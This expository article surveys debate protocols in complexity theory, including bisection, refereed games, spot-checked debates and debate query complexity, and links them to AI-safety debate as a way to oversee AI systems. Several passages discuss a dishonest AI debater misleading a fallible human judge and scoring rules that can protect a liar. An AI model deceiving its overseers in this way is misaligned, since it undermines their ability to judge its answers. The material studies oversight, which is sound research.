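With one prover, by contrast, a fixed number of turns reduces to two messages. Drucker's description of an interactive proof as a debate in which one player writes random strings explains the difference. In the proofs that Babai and Moran merge, at least half of the random strings expose any given lie, so a short list of random strings is likely to expose all possible lies at once. But a debater may have only one reply that exposes a lie. Alice's shorter formula might differ from the original on only one of the 2ⁿ assignments to *n* variables, and Bob has to see her formula to know which one. If he had to speak first, he would need a list of assignments that refutes every shorter formula, which might be too long to write down.

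### From a fixed number of turns to PSPACE

In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied a hypothetical machine that can split into several branches at any step. At some splits it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. These two kinds of split correspond to "there is" and "for every" in a debate. They proved that the problems such machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

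One direction of the proof uses the same path-by-path search that places interactive proofs in PSPACE. The other direction uses bisection, described below, to turn any computation with *S* bits of memory into a debate with a transcript on the order of *S*² bits, even if the computation takes exponentially long. With 1,000 bits of memory, a computation can run for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps before it repeats a state, but the debate needs only about a million bits.

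Some board games can last for even more turns. Fortnow discusses checkers on an *N* × *N* board, where deciding who wins would be a PSPACE problem if the number of moves had a polynomial cap. The actual rules have no cap, and Robson showed in 1984 that the game without one is among the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems that a machine can solve in exponential time. The position always fits in a small memory, but the game may last exponentially long. Chandra and colleagues proved more generally that their branching machines solve exactly the problems in EXP if they have polynomial memory and no time limit.

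### From complexity classes to training

In 2018, Irving and colleagues used this correspondence to compare ways of training AI systems by asking which questions an efficient judge could supervise through feedback.

| Turns | What the judge does | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | answers the question alone | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | checks a proposed answer | NP | reinforcement learning |
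| 2 | weighs an answer and an objection | second level | two-turn games |
| *n*, fixed | weighs *n* statements | *n*-th level | *n*-turn games |
| polynomially many | weighs a full debate | PSPACE | games of variable length |

P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. In supervised learning the human provides the answers, so the system can't learn to answer questions that the human can't. In reinforcement learning the human only has to recognize a good answer. But a flaw may be too subtle for the human to notice, so a second system points it out. That system's criticism may also be flawed.

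Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and they don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. They hope that the system and its training, rather than the judge, will limit what the system can learn. This hope depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they say is an empirical question.

The example of counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question far beyond its abilities. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. In each round, she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half. Bob then picks a half with a wrong count.

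| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 57–64 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 61–64 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 63–64 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 63 is prime. The judge finds that 63 = 7 × 9, and Bob wins. Alice could have placed her extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is always wrong. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes 200 rounds. The judge adds some counts and tests one number for primality, whereas the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

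### Bisection and its trade-off

The same halving works for any deterministic computation. Suppose Alice claims that a program gives a certain result after 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and Bob disagrees. Both know the contents of the program's memory before the first step, which is the starting state. Alice states the contents of memory at the midpoint. Bob picks the first half if her midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. They now dispute a stretch half as long that starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one.

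For example, suppose Alice's states are correct up to step 699,999 and wrong from then on. Her first midpoint, at step 524,288, is correct, so Bob picks the second half. The next midpoint, at step 786,432, is wrong, so he picks the half before it. The third, at step 655,360, is correct. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge carries it out and compares the result with Alice's. If that step is a question to an oracle, the judge can ask it, so bisection works with any oracle, unlike Shamir's protocol.

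Alice can save rounds by dividing the disputed stretch into more than two parts. With 32 parts, she states 31 intermediate points per round, and four rounds are enough because 32⁴ = 2²⁰.

| Parts per round | Rounds | Intermediate states Alice writes | Transcript if each state has 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | about 20,000 bits |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | about 30,000 bits |
| 32 | 4 | 124 | about 124,000 bits |
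| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | about 2 million bits |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 | about 1 billion bits |

Bob writes 20 bits in total in each row, because he always ends up naming one step out of 2²⁰. The last row is the cross-examination protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one wrong step. If each reply takes a day, splitting into 32 parts instead of two cuts the debate from 20 days to four, and the 124,000-bit transcript is still only about 16 kilobytes. Designers of commercial blockchain dispute protocols face the same choice between fewer turns and a shorter transcript.

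PSPACE includes much longer computations, for which the number of bisection rounds must grow with the input. Take a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Halving the computation each round takes 1,000 rounds. Dividing it into 1,024 parts each round takes 100 rounds, and Alice writes 102,300 states in total, which is still feasible. To finish in ten rounds, she would have to divide it into 2¹⁰⁰ parts each round, more than any computer could write down. In general, for 2ⁿ steps and messages of polynomial length, the number of rounds can fall from *n* to about *n*/log *n*.

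A cleverer protocol could conceivably use fewer turns than bisection, but a fixed number is very unlikely to be enough for all of PSPACE. PSPACE has complete problems, to which every other problem in the class reduces. If one of these had a debate with, for example, seven turns, all of PSPACE would lie on the seventh level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse to that level. This argument doesn't settle how slowly the number of turns could grow with the size of the input.

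Irving and colleagues also note that their midpoint protocol fails for computations with random steps. Two honest debaters who simulate a random process separately can reach different midpoints, so a disagreement no longer shows that one of them made a mistake.

### Private questions to each debater

So far both debaters have seen every message. If the judge can question them separately, it can decide harder problems, and fewer turns may be enough. *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, describes the standard model, the refereed game. In this game, a randomized judge exchanges messages with two opposed provers and may hide information from each of them.

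Refereed games with polynomially many turns still decide exactly PSPACE when the judge's coins are public. With private messages they decide exactly EXP, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, which credits Feige and Kilian with showing that such games can decide every problem in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo with showing that they can decide no others. Assuming that EXP is larger than PSPACE, as most theorists believe, hiding the coins lets games with two debaters decide more problems, although Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion shows that it adds no power when there is only one prover.

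The path-by-path search no longer finds the best moves because if Alice doesn't know what the judge asked Bob, she has to make the same move in every situation that looks the same to her. She may also need to choose at random to stay unpredictable. Finding the best strategies then requires considering exponentially many situations together, which Koller and Megiddo's method does in exponential time.

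Private questions also reduce the number of turns needed. Feige and Kilian proved that when each debater takes a single turn and both answer in parallel, the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. One private exchange with each debater therefore replaces polynomially many public turns. Much less is known about intermediate numbers of turns, and *Class Description* lists as open whether games with any larger fixed number of turns still decide only PSPACE.

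These results are limited when applied to human judgment. Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP translates formulas into polynomials, as the proof of Shamir's theorem does, so unlike bisection it doesn't carry over to arbitrary oracles.

### Two servers, one of them honest

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied the two-debater model to cloud computing under the name refereed delegation. A client gives the same program to two or more servers and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest, without knowing which one. If two servers disagree, the client uses bisection to find the first step on which they differ and carries out that step itself.

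For a program with a gigabyte of memory, sending 20 midpoint states in full would take 20 gigabytes. The servers instead send a short fingerprint of each state, computed with a hash function for which no one can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint. With 256-bit fingerprints, 20 midpoints take 5,120 bits. At the end, the servers reveal only the few memory cells that the disputed step uses, along with short proofs that these cells match the fingerprint. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the running time, and the method works for any efficiently computable function. Because it relies on the hash function, the method protects the client only against servers with limited computing power.

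Kol and Raz studied how much communication competing provers can save by using more rounds when the computation is a circuit. For a circuit with *s* gates and depth *d*, their protocol with *r* rounds needs about *d*^(1/*r*) bits, multiplied by a power of log *s*. As with bisection, the first few extra rounds save the most. Ignoring the log factor, the protocol needs about a million bits for a circuit of depth one million with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

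### A judge who can be misled

Human judges make mistakes, so the turn counts may not mean the same thing for them. *Alternation* and its successors treat the judge as an algorithm that always carries out its check correctly. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post about AI debate, argues that a dishonest opening statement will probably mislead a human judge who hears nothing else. If so, the first turn doesn't give the judge the power of NP, and later turns mainly expose earlier dishonesty rather than let the judge decide harder questions.

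In the comments, the post's author gives the example of a person choosing a travelling salesman's route with advice from an AI system. An ideal judge would add up the distances. This person approves any route the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the sum, but can correct the mistake when someone explains it. If an opponent uses a second turn to point out that the distances don't add up, the person only reaches the judgment an ideal judge would have made after the first turn.

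The holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, in which the judge's choice changes with each statement, can be interpreted in two ways. In the formal model, a debate that stops after two statements answers a different question from one that stops after four. For a human who wants to know where to go on holiday, stopping early gives the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate continue until one debater resigns, even if the judge already feels sure.

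The post also questions how the judge is supposed to behave in a PSPACE debate. In the prime-counting example, the judge can't check a count for a large range and has to accept it unless Bob disputes it. Accepting it is reasonable only if at least one debater is honest and able to find any error. A judge who assesses every statement on its own merits can't rely on such counts and, by the post's estimate, gets only the power of NP, even when both debaters are honest.

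Rohin Shah replied in the comments that a judge who may answer "I don't know" would recover the power of NP after one turn, because persuasive words without a valid certificate would no longer win. He also said the comparison with complexity classes shows how far debate could extend an ideal judge's abilities, but he didn't take it as evidence that debate is safe with a fallible one. The author accepted the result for ideal judges but thought we can learn little from it about messier questions.

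They then discussed whether honest debaters would win at all. The post assumes that every dishonest argument has a refutation that the judge will accept. If honest arguments also have convincing but false refutations, each side can keep answering the other, and whoever speaks last wins. The post tries to prevent this with a scoring rule. A debater gains one point for a convincing refutation, and the debater whose argument is refuted loses two. A refutation therefore gains points on average only if the chance of a convincing counter-refutation is below one half. Shah pointed out that this can protect a liar, because an honest opponent who expects a false counter-refutation does better by conceding. He argued that if every argument has a convincing refutation, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome, and the author agreed.

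The honest debater wins if every chain of false refutations ends before the debate does, because the honest debater then makes the last convincing argument. A debate with a fallible judge therefore needs enough turns to get through those chains, as well as the turns that the problem itself requires. The theorems do not bound the length of these chains, because it depends on which false arguments people believe.

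## How few bits of a debate the judge must read

In all of these debates the judge reads every message. Skipping some of them seems risky, because a debater could hide the decisive mistake in a part that the judge never looks at. Yet debates can still decide every problem in PSPACE when the judge reads very little. A judge who flips coins and reads the input for free needs only a constant number of bits of the transcript. A judge without coins, for whom input bits count too, needs on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* bits. (All logarithms in this section are to base 2.)

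### Debates with random spot checks

The idea of spot checks comes from written proofs. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992, every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a proof that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The proof must be in a format that spreads any error over many places. A correct proof always passes, and a proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. A written proof is a debate with a single turn, so the natural next question was whether a judge could check longer debates in the same way.

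Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that debates in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits of the transcript can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The judge also reads the whole input and flips on the order of log *n* coins, where *n* is the input length. The input and the coin flips alone determine which bits the judge reads, so the choice can't depend on bits already read. If the claim is true, Bob, who argues for it, can make the judge accept with certainty. If it is false, Alice, who argues against it, can keep the chance of acceptance to at most one half, and repeating the check lowers it further.

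The proof starts with a judge who reads a constant number of whole turns. Bob and Alice debate a formula that begins "there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ …", with Bob setting the odd-numbered variables and Alice the even-numbered ones. If each turn contained only one value, the judge would have to read all *n* turns to evaluate the formula. The last speaker could list all the values in one turn, but might misquote the opponent. So every turn restates the debate so far as a tree containing the debater's reply to every line of play the opponent has put forward. An honest debater never changes a reply, so each new tree contains the debater's previous one.

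The judge reads the last tree from each debater. The two trees have exactly one line of play in common, because each debater gives only one reply in any situation. If this line sets all the variables, the judge evaluates the formula. If it stops early, one of the debaters has been stalling, so the judge picks one of Bob's earlier turns at random and reads it with Alice's turn just before it. The judge checks that both turns agree with the final trees and that Bob answered Alice's latest challenge.

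A cheating Bob can pass this check in at most *n* − 1 of his turns, because he must extend the common line each time he passes. With *g* turns in total, the judge's error is at most 2(*n* − 1)/(*g* − 3). For 100 variables and 2,003 turns, this bound is about 10%, and the judge reads at most four turns.

To let the judge read a few bits instead of a few whole turns, the debaters encode each turn with an error-correcting code, so that any two different messages differ in many places. Bob then adds one last turn, in which he writes a checkable proof for every possible outcome of the judge's coins. Each proof shows that the judge who reads whole turns would have accepted, or that Alice did not encode her turns properly. The new judge flips the coins and spot-checks the matching proof. With on the order of log *n* coins, there are only polynomially many outcomes, so Bob's last turn is long but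 feasible.

In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and the same two colleagues later replaced one debater with random moves. They showed that reading a constant number of bits is still enough to judge debates for every problem in PSPACE. An interactive proof amounts to a debate of this kind, so a judge can spot-check interactive proofs too. Spot checks can also work when the number of turns is fixed. Drucker cites a result by Ko and Lin that for every problem on the *k*-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, either the problem or its complement has a *k*-turn debate that a judge can check in this way.

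Spot checks also explain why some games are hard even to approximate. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, with one trying to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause is like one possible spot check, since it involves only three variables. Condon and colleagues showed that, for some constant ratio below one, approximating the number of clauses this player can guarantee to satisfy to within that ratio is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

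### Stable debates

These debates have transcripts of polynomial length, but the polynomial is large. Drucker measures the length in terms of *s*, the number of gates in a circuit for the original judge, who reads everything. He estimates that the 1995 approach needs a length of at least *s*³, even with the best components that became available later. His own method needs only *s* times a power of log *s*, and it uses about log *s* coins, plus a term on the order of log log *s*.

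In an ordinary debate of 1,000 one-bit turns, changing one bit may turn a rejected transcript into an accepted one. A judge who reads ten random bits has a 1% chance of seeing that bit. Drucker therefore first makes the debate stable, which means that if the claim is false, Alice can force a transcript that differs from every acceptable one in at least a fixed fraction of its bits. Bob then adds a final turn with a proof that the transcript is acceptable. The proof is of a type designed so that a judge who reads a constant number of bits of the proof and the transcript has a good chance of catching Bob if the transcript is far from every acceptable one.

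An ordinary error-correcting code can't make a debate stable, because it encodes a whole message at once and each turn in a debate depends on the replies before it. Encoding every turn separately isn't enough, because one turn is still a tiny part of the transcript. Earlier constructions solved this by having each turn repeat all the previous moves, so that altering an early move would require altering every later turn as well. For 1,000 one-bit turns, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 bits.

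Drucker avoids the repetition with a technique that Schulman invented for conversations over a noisy line and Braverman and Rao later improved. In Drucker's code, each symbol a debater sends is a weighted sum, modulo a fixed prime, of everything that debater has encoded so far. If two histories first differ at the tenth entry, their encodings differ in at least seven-eighths of the places from the tenth onward. An early move therefore affects symbols throughout the rest of the transcript. Each turn adds only one symbol from a fixed alphabet, so the transcript grows by a constant factor instead of quadratically.

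Braverman and Rao's method recovers a conversation even if noise corrupts almost a quarter of the symbols. The same property makes a debate stable, even though it has no noisy line, because two transcripts that differ in only a few places decode to the same debate and so have the same winner.

The debaters must follow the encoding, but only Bob needs checking. Stability matters only when the claim is false, and then Alice is the honest debater and will follow the encoding anyway. After the encoded debate, Bob copies the whole transcript once in an ordinary error-correcting code. The debaters then hold a second debate, with a constant number of turns, about whether he followed the rules. The judge for this second debate needs only a circuit of linear size.

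When Drucker wrote his paper, nobody knew how to construct an explicit code of the required kind, but there was a proof that one with a short description exists. In his protocol, Bob proposes a description, and Alice can refute it by naming two histories whose encodings are too similar.

Drucker did not try to keep the number of turns low. It grows by a constant factor if the original debate alternates single bits, but may grow much more if the original turns are long. He also thinks it unlikely that the transcript can always stay close to the length of the original debate, which may be far below *s*.

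### Debate query complexity

Condon and colleagues don't count the judge's reading of the input, which may be most of the judge's work if the input is a long document. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) do count it. They define the debate query complexity of a function *f*, or DQC(*f*), as the smallest number ℓ for which some debate always decides *f* correctly with a judge who reads at most ℓ bits of the input and transcript combined. The judge flips no coins but may choose each bit based on the bits already read. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Changing which debater starts changes DQC(*f*) by at most one.

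Circuits whose gates each have two inputs give two upper bounds on DQC, one based on the circuit's depth and the other on its size (the number of gates).

Suppose the circuit consists of AND and OR gates. Alice claims its output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1. The debaters start at the output gate and move down one gate at a time. At an AND gate, Alice chooses which input to follow, because a single 0 makes the gate output 0. At an OR gate, Bob chooses, because a single 1 makes the gate output 1. When they reach an input bit, the judge reads it and declares its value to be the circuit's output.

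If the output really is 0, Alice can make sure that every gate on the path has the value 0. At an AND gate with the value 0, she picks an input that is 0. At an OR gate with the value 0, both inputs are 0, so Bob's choice makes no difference. If the output is 1, Bob can keep the path on gates with the value 1 in the same way. The judge reads one bit for each choice and one input bit, so

DQC(*f*) ≤ depth + 1.

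This adapts a game by Karchmer and Wigderson in which two players hold different inputs and have to find a place where the inputs differ. In a debate, both players hold the same input, so one of them is making false claims about it.

In cross-examination, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he pointed to the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

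If the output is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the output is 1, Alice has to write 0 for it, or Bob will point to the output gate. At least one of her values is then false. Going up from the inputs, Bob finds the first false value, which belongs to a gate whose own inputs are correct, and points to it. The pointer takes log(size) bits, rounded up, and the judge reads three more, so

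DQC(*f*) ≤ log(size) + 3.

For example, a balanced tree of alternating AND and OR gates with 1,024 inputs has 10 levels and 1,023 gates. A judge without debaters may have to read all 1,024 inputs. In the walk down the tree, each debater makes five one-bit choices, and the judge reads those 10 bits and one input, 11 bits in total. In cross-examination, Alice writes 1,023 bits, Bob writes a 10-bit pointer, and the judge reads 13 bits in total.

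No protocol can evaluate this tree with 10 queries. The first query always goes to the same place, the second can go to either of two places depending on the first answer, the third to any of four, and so on. Ten queries can therefore reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different places over all possible runs, so at least one of the 1,024 inputs is never queried. Changing that input would not change the judge's verdict on any transcript, so it could not change which debater can force a win. But every input to the tree can affect its output. The same reasoning shows that DQC(*f*) is greater than log *n* for every function that depends on all *n* of its inputs.

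Cross-examination does better on other functions. The parity function, which is 1 when the input has an odd number of 1s, needs 1,023 XOR gates for 1,024 inputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Cross-examination works with any two-input gate, so 13 queries are enough. The walk down the circuit follows only one input of each gate, and one input of an XOR gate proves nothing about its output without the other. The debaters can replace each XOR gate with two levels of AND and OR gates, but this doubles the depth to 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their depth bound for circuits with any kind of gate, but they prove it only for AND and OR.

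| Function | Walking down the circuit | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| AND/OR tree with 1,024 inputs | 11 queries, 10-bit transcript | 13 queries, 1,033-bit transcript |
| Parity of 1,024 inputs | 21 queries, 20-bit transcript | 13 queries, 1,033-bit transcript |
| AND/OR circuit with about a million gates and depth 1,024 | 1,025 queries, 1,024-bit transcript | 23 queries, transcript of about a million bits |

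These lengths leave out filler bits, which the judge never reads. Cross-examination helps most for deep circuits with few gates, but Alice always has to write out the whole computation.

### Cross-examining the judge

For hard problems, a circuit for *f* may have exponentially many gates. Even with unlimited computing power, Alice would then have to write an exponentially long transcript, and Bob's pointer alone could be as long as the input. But in PSPACE debates the judge's computation is short, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debaters cross-examine that computation instead of the original problem.

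Alice and Bob first hold the ordinary debate, for example about a quantified formula. The original judge would now read the whole transcript and run a circuit with *m* gates on it. Instead, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The new judge checks only this gate. If one of the gate's inputs is a bit of the earlier transcript or of the original input, the judge looks it up there. This gives the cross-examination lemma: if a debate for *f* has a judge with a circuit of *m* gates, then

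DQC(*f*) ≤ log *m* + 3.

If the original judge's circuit has a million gates, the new judge reads 23 bits. Cross-examining the new judge in turn wouldn't reduce this number. Bob can point the new judge to any of about a million gates, so a circuit for the new judge also needs about a million gates, and a second pointer would be as long as the first.

For a problem in PSPACE, *m* is polynomial in *n*. If *m* is *n*^*c*, then log *m* is *c* · log *n*, so on the order of log *n* queries are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse, so the functions with DQC on the order of log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

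The suffix "/poly" means that the machine receives advice, an extra string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. All inputs of 1,000 bits come with the same advice, and the advice need not be computable. Advice is needed because DQC treats each input length separately, so the judge can follow a different rule for each length, and no single program has to produce all these rules. Suppose *f* outputs 1 on every input of length *n* if the *n*-th computer program eventually halts, and 0 otherwise. No program computes *f*, because no program can decide which programs halt. But *f* gives the same answer on all inputs of a given length, so some judge outputs that answer without reading anything, and the DQC is zero. One bit of advice for each length is also enough to compute *f*.

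For the converse, suppose the judge makes *a* · log *n* queries. A look-up table can list where the judge reads next after each sequence of answers, and the verdict at the end. It needs fewer than *n*^*a* entries for the queries, so it has polynomial length and can serve as advice. With 20 queries, it lists about a million questions. Deleting the rounds that the judge never reads cuts the transcript to polynomial length too. The result is a polynomial-length debate with an efficient judge who uses advice, and such debates decide exactly PSPACE/poly.

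### Constant or logarithmic

The constant from 1995 and the logarithm from 2026 both describe PSPACE problems, but they count different things.

| | Condon and colleagues | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | free | counts |
| What directs the judge to a place in the transcript | coins | bits already read, such as Bob's pointer |
| Errors | possible when the claim is false | none |
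| Bits read for a PSPACE problem | constant | on the order of log *n* |

Naming a place in a transcript of polynomial length takes on the order of log *n* bits. In the 1995 model those bits come from the judge's coin flips, which don't count as reading, while in cross-examination they come from Bob's pointer, which the judge must read. Condon and colleagues note that without coin flips, a judge in the 1995 model who reads a constant number of bits can decide only the problems in P. The judge would always read the same few places for a given input, and could work out unaided how the debaters would fill them. The deterministic judge of 2026 avoids this limitation by using Bob's pointer to choose where to look next.

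Randomness can't remove the logarithm if reads of input bits count as queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any function that depends on all *n* input bits, a randomised judge with an error of at most one third still needs at least log *n* − 3 queries. For each position *i*, their proof takes two inputs that differ only in bit *i* but have different answers. Alice plays as if the input were the one with answer 0, and Bob as if it were the one with answer 1. The resulting transcript is valid for both inputs, because each debater is honest about one of them, so the judge can tell which answer is correct only by reading bit *i* of the input.

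Suppose there are 1,024 pairs of inputs and the judge makes six queries. Once the coins are fixed, six queries can reach at most 63 different places. For at least 961 of the pairs, the judge never reads the bit that distinguishes the two inputs, so it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one. On a random one of the 2,048 inputs, with its transcript, the judge therefore errs with probability at least 46.9%. This holds for every outcome of the coins, so it also holds on average over them, and the judge must err at least that often on some input. The theorem therefore requires at least seven queries. The argument has some slack, since even with eight queries the error would be more than 37%.

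Coins can still save a limited number of queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a randomised judge needs *q* queries for a debate with *k* rounds, then DQC(*f*) is less than *q* + log(2*k* + *n*) + 10, where log(2*k* + *n*) is the number of bits needed to name a place in the input or transcript. A randomised judge picks one of many fixed reading plans. By a theorem of Newman's, the majority verdict of 12(2*k* + *n*) well-chosen plans is always correct, and the debaters can cross-examine a circuit that computes this majority. For instance, if the randomised judge makes 20 queries and the input and transcript total a million bits, a deterministic judge needs fewer than 50 queries.

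### The link to circuit lower bounds

Every function that depends on all its inputs has a DQC above log *n*, but it is hard to prove that a particular function needs many more queries. Cross-examination turns any small circuit into a debate with few queries, so a proof that *f* needs many queries is also a proof that *f* has no small circuit. If DQC(*f*) is at least log *n* + 6, then

log *n* + 6 ≤ DQC(*f*) ≤ log(size) + 3,

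so log(size) is at least log *n* + 3, and every circuit for *f* has at least 8*n* gates.

Most functions need exponentially many gates, but proving this for a particular problem is much harder. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a specific problem in NP is about 5*n* gates, which Iwama and Morizumi proved in 2002. Proving that such a problem needs 8*n* gates would be a breakthrough. A proof that some problem in NP needs just six queries more than log *n* would therefore be a major result in circuit complexity.

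This calculation treats circuit sizes as powers of two. With 1,024 inputs, a circuit of size 5*n* has 5,120 gates, and a pointer to one of them takes 13 bits. Cross-examination then takes 16 queries, which is log *n* + 6, so a lower bound of 16 queries would be compatible with a circuit of this size. A lower bound of 17 would rule out all circuits with up to 8,192 gates, or 8*n*. At lengths just above a power of two, the rounding has the opposite effect, so a lower bound of log *n* + 6 that held at every length would still improve on 5*n*.

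Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that either every problem in P has a DQC very close to log *n*, or someone could improve the known circuit lower bounds by studying debates. It is also possible that lower bounds on DQC are as hard to prove as lower bounds on circuits.

### A million-bit input

The judge must make at least 20 queries to decide a function that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, because the base-2 log of a million is about 19.9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is, but the number their protocol needs depends on the size of the original judge's circuit.

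| Gates in the judge's circuit | For *n* = 1,000,000 | Bits in Bob's pointer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 10⁶ | 20 | 23 |
| 10*n* | 10⁷ | 24 | 27 |
| *n*² | 10¹² | 40 | 43 |
| *n*³ | 10¹⁸ | 60 | 63 |

For some hard problems, the estimate of 20 is close. Drucker notes that deciding whether a quantified formula is true, one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, has debates in which the judge's circuit is only a constant factor larger than the formula. With ten gates per bit, the judge would read 27 bits. In general, if a machine can solve a problem with *S* bits of memory, the judge's circuit has about *S*² gates, apart from logarithmic factors. If the memory is as large as the input, the circuit has about *n*² gates and the judge reads 43 bits. If the memory is *n*² bits, the circuit has about *n*⁴ gates and the judge reads 83 bits.

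The number of queries depends on the problem but stays small. Better protocols may exist, so the true number for a problem in the *n*² row could be anywhere from 20 to 43. For a problem in NP, even proving that 27 queries are necessary would rule out circuits with up to 8.4 million gates, compared with 5 million for the best known bound.

The debaters have to do much more work. With *n*² gates, Alice writes a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, and Bob has to find the first mistake in them. The judge reads only 43 bits. Forty of these are an address, which a computer could look up in one step. The other three concern a single logic gate, and checking them takes no expertise.

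The lemma also assumes that both debaters know the judge's circuit. If the original judge is a person, no such circuit is available, so Alice can't write out its gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries such a judge would need, and what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on debaters with limited computing power, counts questions put to human judgment instead of bits read.

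## Deleting the rounds the judge never reads

Debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads, so a debate with few queries can still have an extremely long transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the judge uses no randomness, any debate with at most *q* queries can be cut to fewer than 2^*q* rounds, with the same judge and the same answers. They do this by deleting every round that the judge never reads. When *q* is on the order of log *n*, this leaves polynomially many rounds, and the proof about PSPACE/poly depends on that bound.

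### Which bits the judge can reach

As before, Alice argues for the answer 0 and writes the bits *a*₁, *a*₂, …, while Bob argues for 1 and writes *b*₁, *b*₂, …. A judge who makes *q* adaptive queries can read at most 2^*q* − 1 different positions across all possible runs, by the counting argument used for the AND/OR tree. If every remaining round contains at least one of these positions, at most 2^*q* − 1 rounds remain.

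A round counts as unread only if the judge never reads it on any input or transcript. In the cross-examination of a circuit with 1,023 gates, the judge reads 13 bits per run, but Bob can point to any gate, so those bits could include any of Alice's 1,023 values and none of the values can be deleted.

### Why deletion is not obviously safe

Deleting the unread parts of a written proof is trivial. In the University of Washington's lecture notes *Probablistically Checkable Proofs*, a proof is a large table in which the verifier looks up a few entries. If *r* coin flips alone determine which *q* entries the verifier looks up, it can reach at most *q* · 2^*r* entries, and the prover can leave out the rest. The prover fills in the whole table at once, so no entry is a response to another.

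In a debate, a move that the judge reads may respond to one that the judge doesn't read. Suppose the judge reads only *b*₂ and *b*₃ and accepts if they are equal. Bob can win by copying *a*₁ both times, in which case the unread bit *a*₁ determines both bits that the judge reads. If the designer deletes round 1, this strategy is undefined because there is no *a*₁ to copy.

Bob could obviously write two zeros instead. But the proof has to cover every debate, including those whose winning strategies are too complicated for anyone to spot a replacement by looking at them.

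### Inventing the missing move

Suppose the judge never reads round *i*. In the shortened debate, the debaters play the first *i* − 1 rounds as before and then go straight to round *i* + 1. The honest debater fills the gap privately:

- If the correct answer is 0, Alice works out the bit *a*ᵢ that her old strategy would write and assumes that Bob replied with 0.
- If the correct answer is 1, Bob assumes that Alice wrote 0 and works out the bit *b*ᵢ with which his old strategy would reply.

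The honest debater then continues with the old strategy as if both moves had taken place. The opponent may do anything.

The honest debater still wins the shortened debate. Putting the two invented bits back into any finished transcript of it gives a possible transcript of the original debate in which the honest debater followed the old strategy throughout. That strategy beats every opponent, including one who writes 0 in round *i*, so the judge would decide for the honest debater. The judge reads neither of the restored bits, so the verdict is the same without them.

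The argument works whichever answer is correct, so the shortened debate decides the same question. The designer can keep deleting unread rounds this way, one at a time, until every remaining round contains a bit the judge might read.

The choice of 0 is arbitrary, but the honest debater has to stick to it. In the copying example, Bob assumes that *a*₁ was 0 and writes two zeros. If he assumed 0 in one round and 1 in the next, he would write two different bits and lose.

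The debaters still have to work out their moves in the deleted rounds, and they need to know the input to do so. If the original debate had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds, the honest debater might have to simulate nearly all of them before writing the next bit. The model allows this because it gives debaters unlimited computing power.

A move the judge never reads cannot change which debater can force a win, though it can change the result of a particular debate, for example by confusing a weak opponent.

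### An example with three rounds

Suppose a debate has three rounds, and the judge first reads *a*₁. If *a*₁ is 0, the judge reads and outputs the first input bit, *x*₁. If *a*₁ is 1, the judge reads and outputs *b*₃.

This debate decides *x*₁. If *x*₁ is 0, Alice writes *a*₁ = 0, and the judge outputs 0. If *x*₁ is 1, Alice cannot avoid losing, because if she writes 0, the judge reads *x*₁ and outputs 1, and if she writes 1, Bob can win with *b*₃ = 1.

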